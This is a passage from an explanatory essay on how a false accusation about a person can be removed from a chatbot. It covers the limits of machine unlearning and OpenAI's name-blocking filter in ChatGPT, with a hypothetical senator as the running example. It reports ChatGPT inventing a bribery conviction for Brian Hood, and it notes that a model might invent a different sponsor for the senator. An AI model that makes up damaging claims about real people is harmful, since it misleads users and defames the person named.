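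Hidden information matters less for a false accusation than for a secret, because Quist mainly needs the chatbot to stop repeating the claim. But hiding the claim might not satisfy a regulator who orders its deletion, and the claim can sometimes resurface. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can bring back forgotten knowledge, although Hu and colleagues found that this recovered little of the private information in their experiments. The survey also reports that most experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and that current methods can't handle the continual requests a commercial service would receive.

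A model may also infer a removed claim from the information that remains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) criticizes tests that treat facts as separate, since one fact can often be inferred from others. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), even a model that had never been trained on the target facts often revealed them when asked directly, because it had learned general patterns from similar data. If a developer removes the claim about the payments but leaves a dozen jokes about Quist lifting bills in a gym, the model might well infer that she has a sponsor.

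Unlearning also doesn't supply a true answer. When someone asks about Quist's outside income, a model that no longer connects her with Iron Aisle may invent a different sponsor unless it has learned to answer "I don't know."

### Blocking the name

OpenAI used a much blunter method in ChatGPT, a fixed filter that cut the chatbot off when certain names came up, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The first person on the list was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT had generated the false claim that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. In late 2024 the list also included the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, as well as David Faber and Guido Scorza.

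OpenAI's reasons for blocking each name are less certain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* treats the explanations as speculation. Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards replied in the comments that the filter dated from April 2023, after the settlement with Hood, and was meant to stop false statements about people.

The filter did not change the model. Willison (2024) noted that the filter affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. A product built on that service could therefore have kept repeating the same claims.

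It also blocked far more than the false statements. 404 Media reported that typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error and ended the chat. Users couldn't ask about Hood's whistleblowing or Turley's legal work, and presumably couldn't get a summary of a document that mentioned either man. A block also affects everyone who shares the name of the person who complained. The name "David Mayer", which OpenAI later unblocked, caused the same error, though it was unclear which David Mayer the company meant.

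Such a filter would serve a senator especially badly, because voters have good reasons to ask about her. A narrower filter could block only the answers about Quist that make the Iron Aisle claim. It would have to recognize the claim in many wordings and languages, but still allow answers that correctly describe it as a joke.
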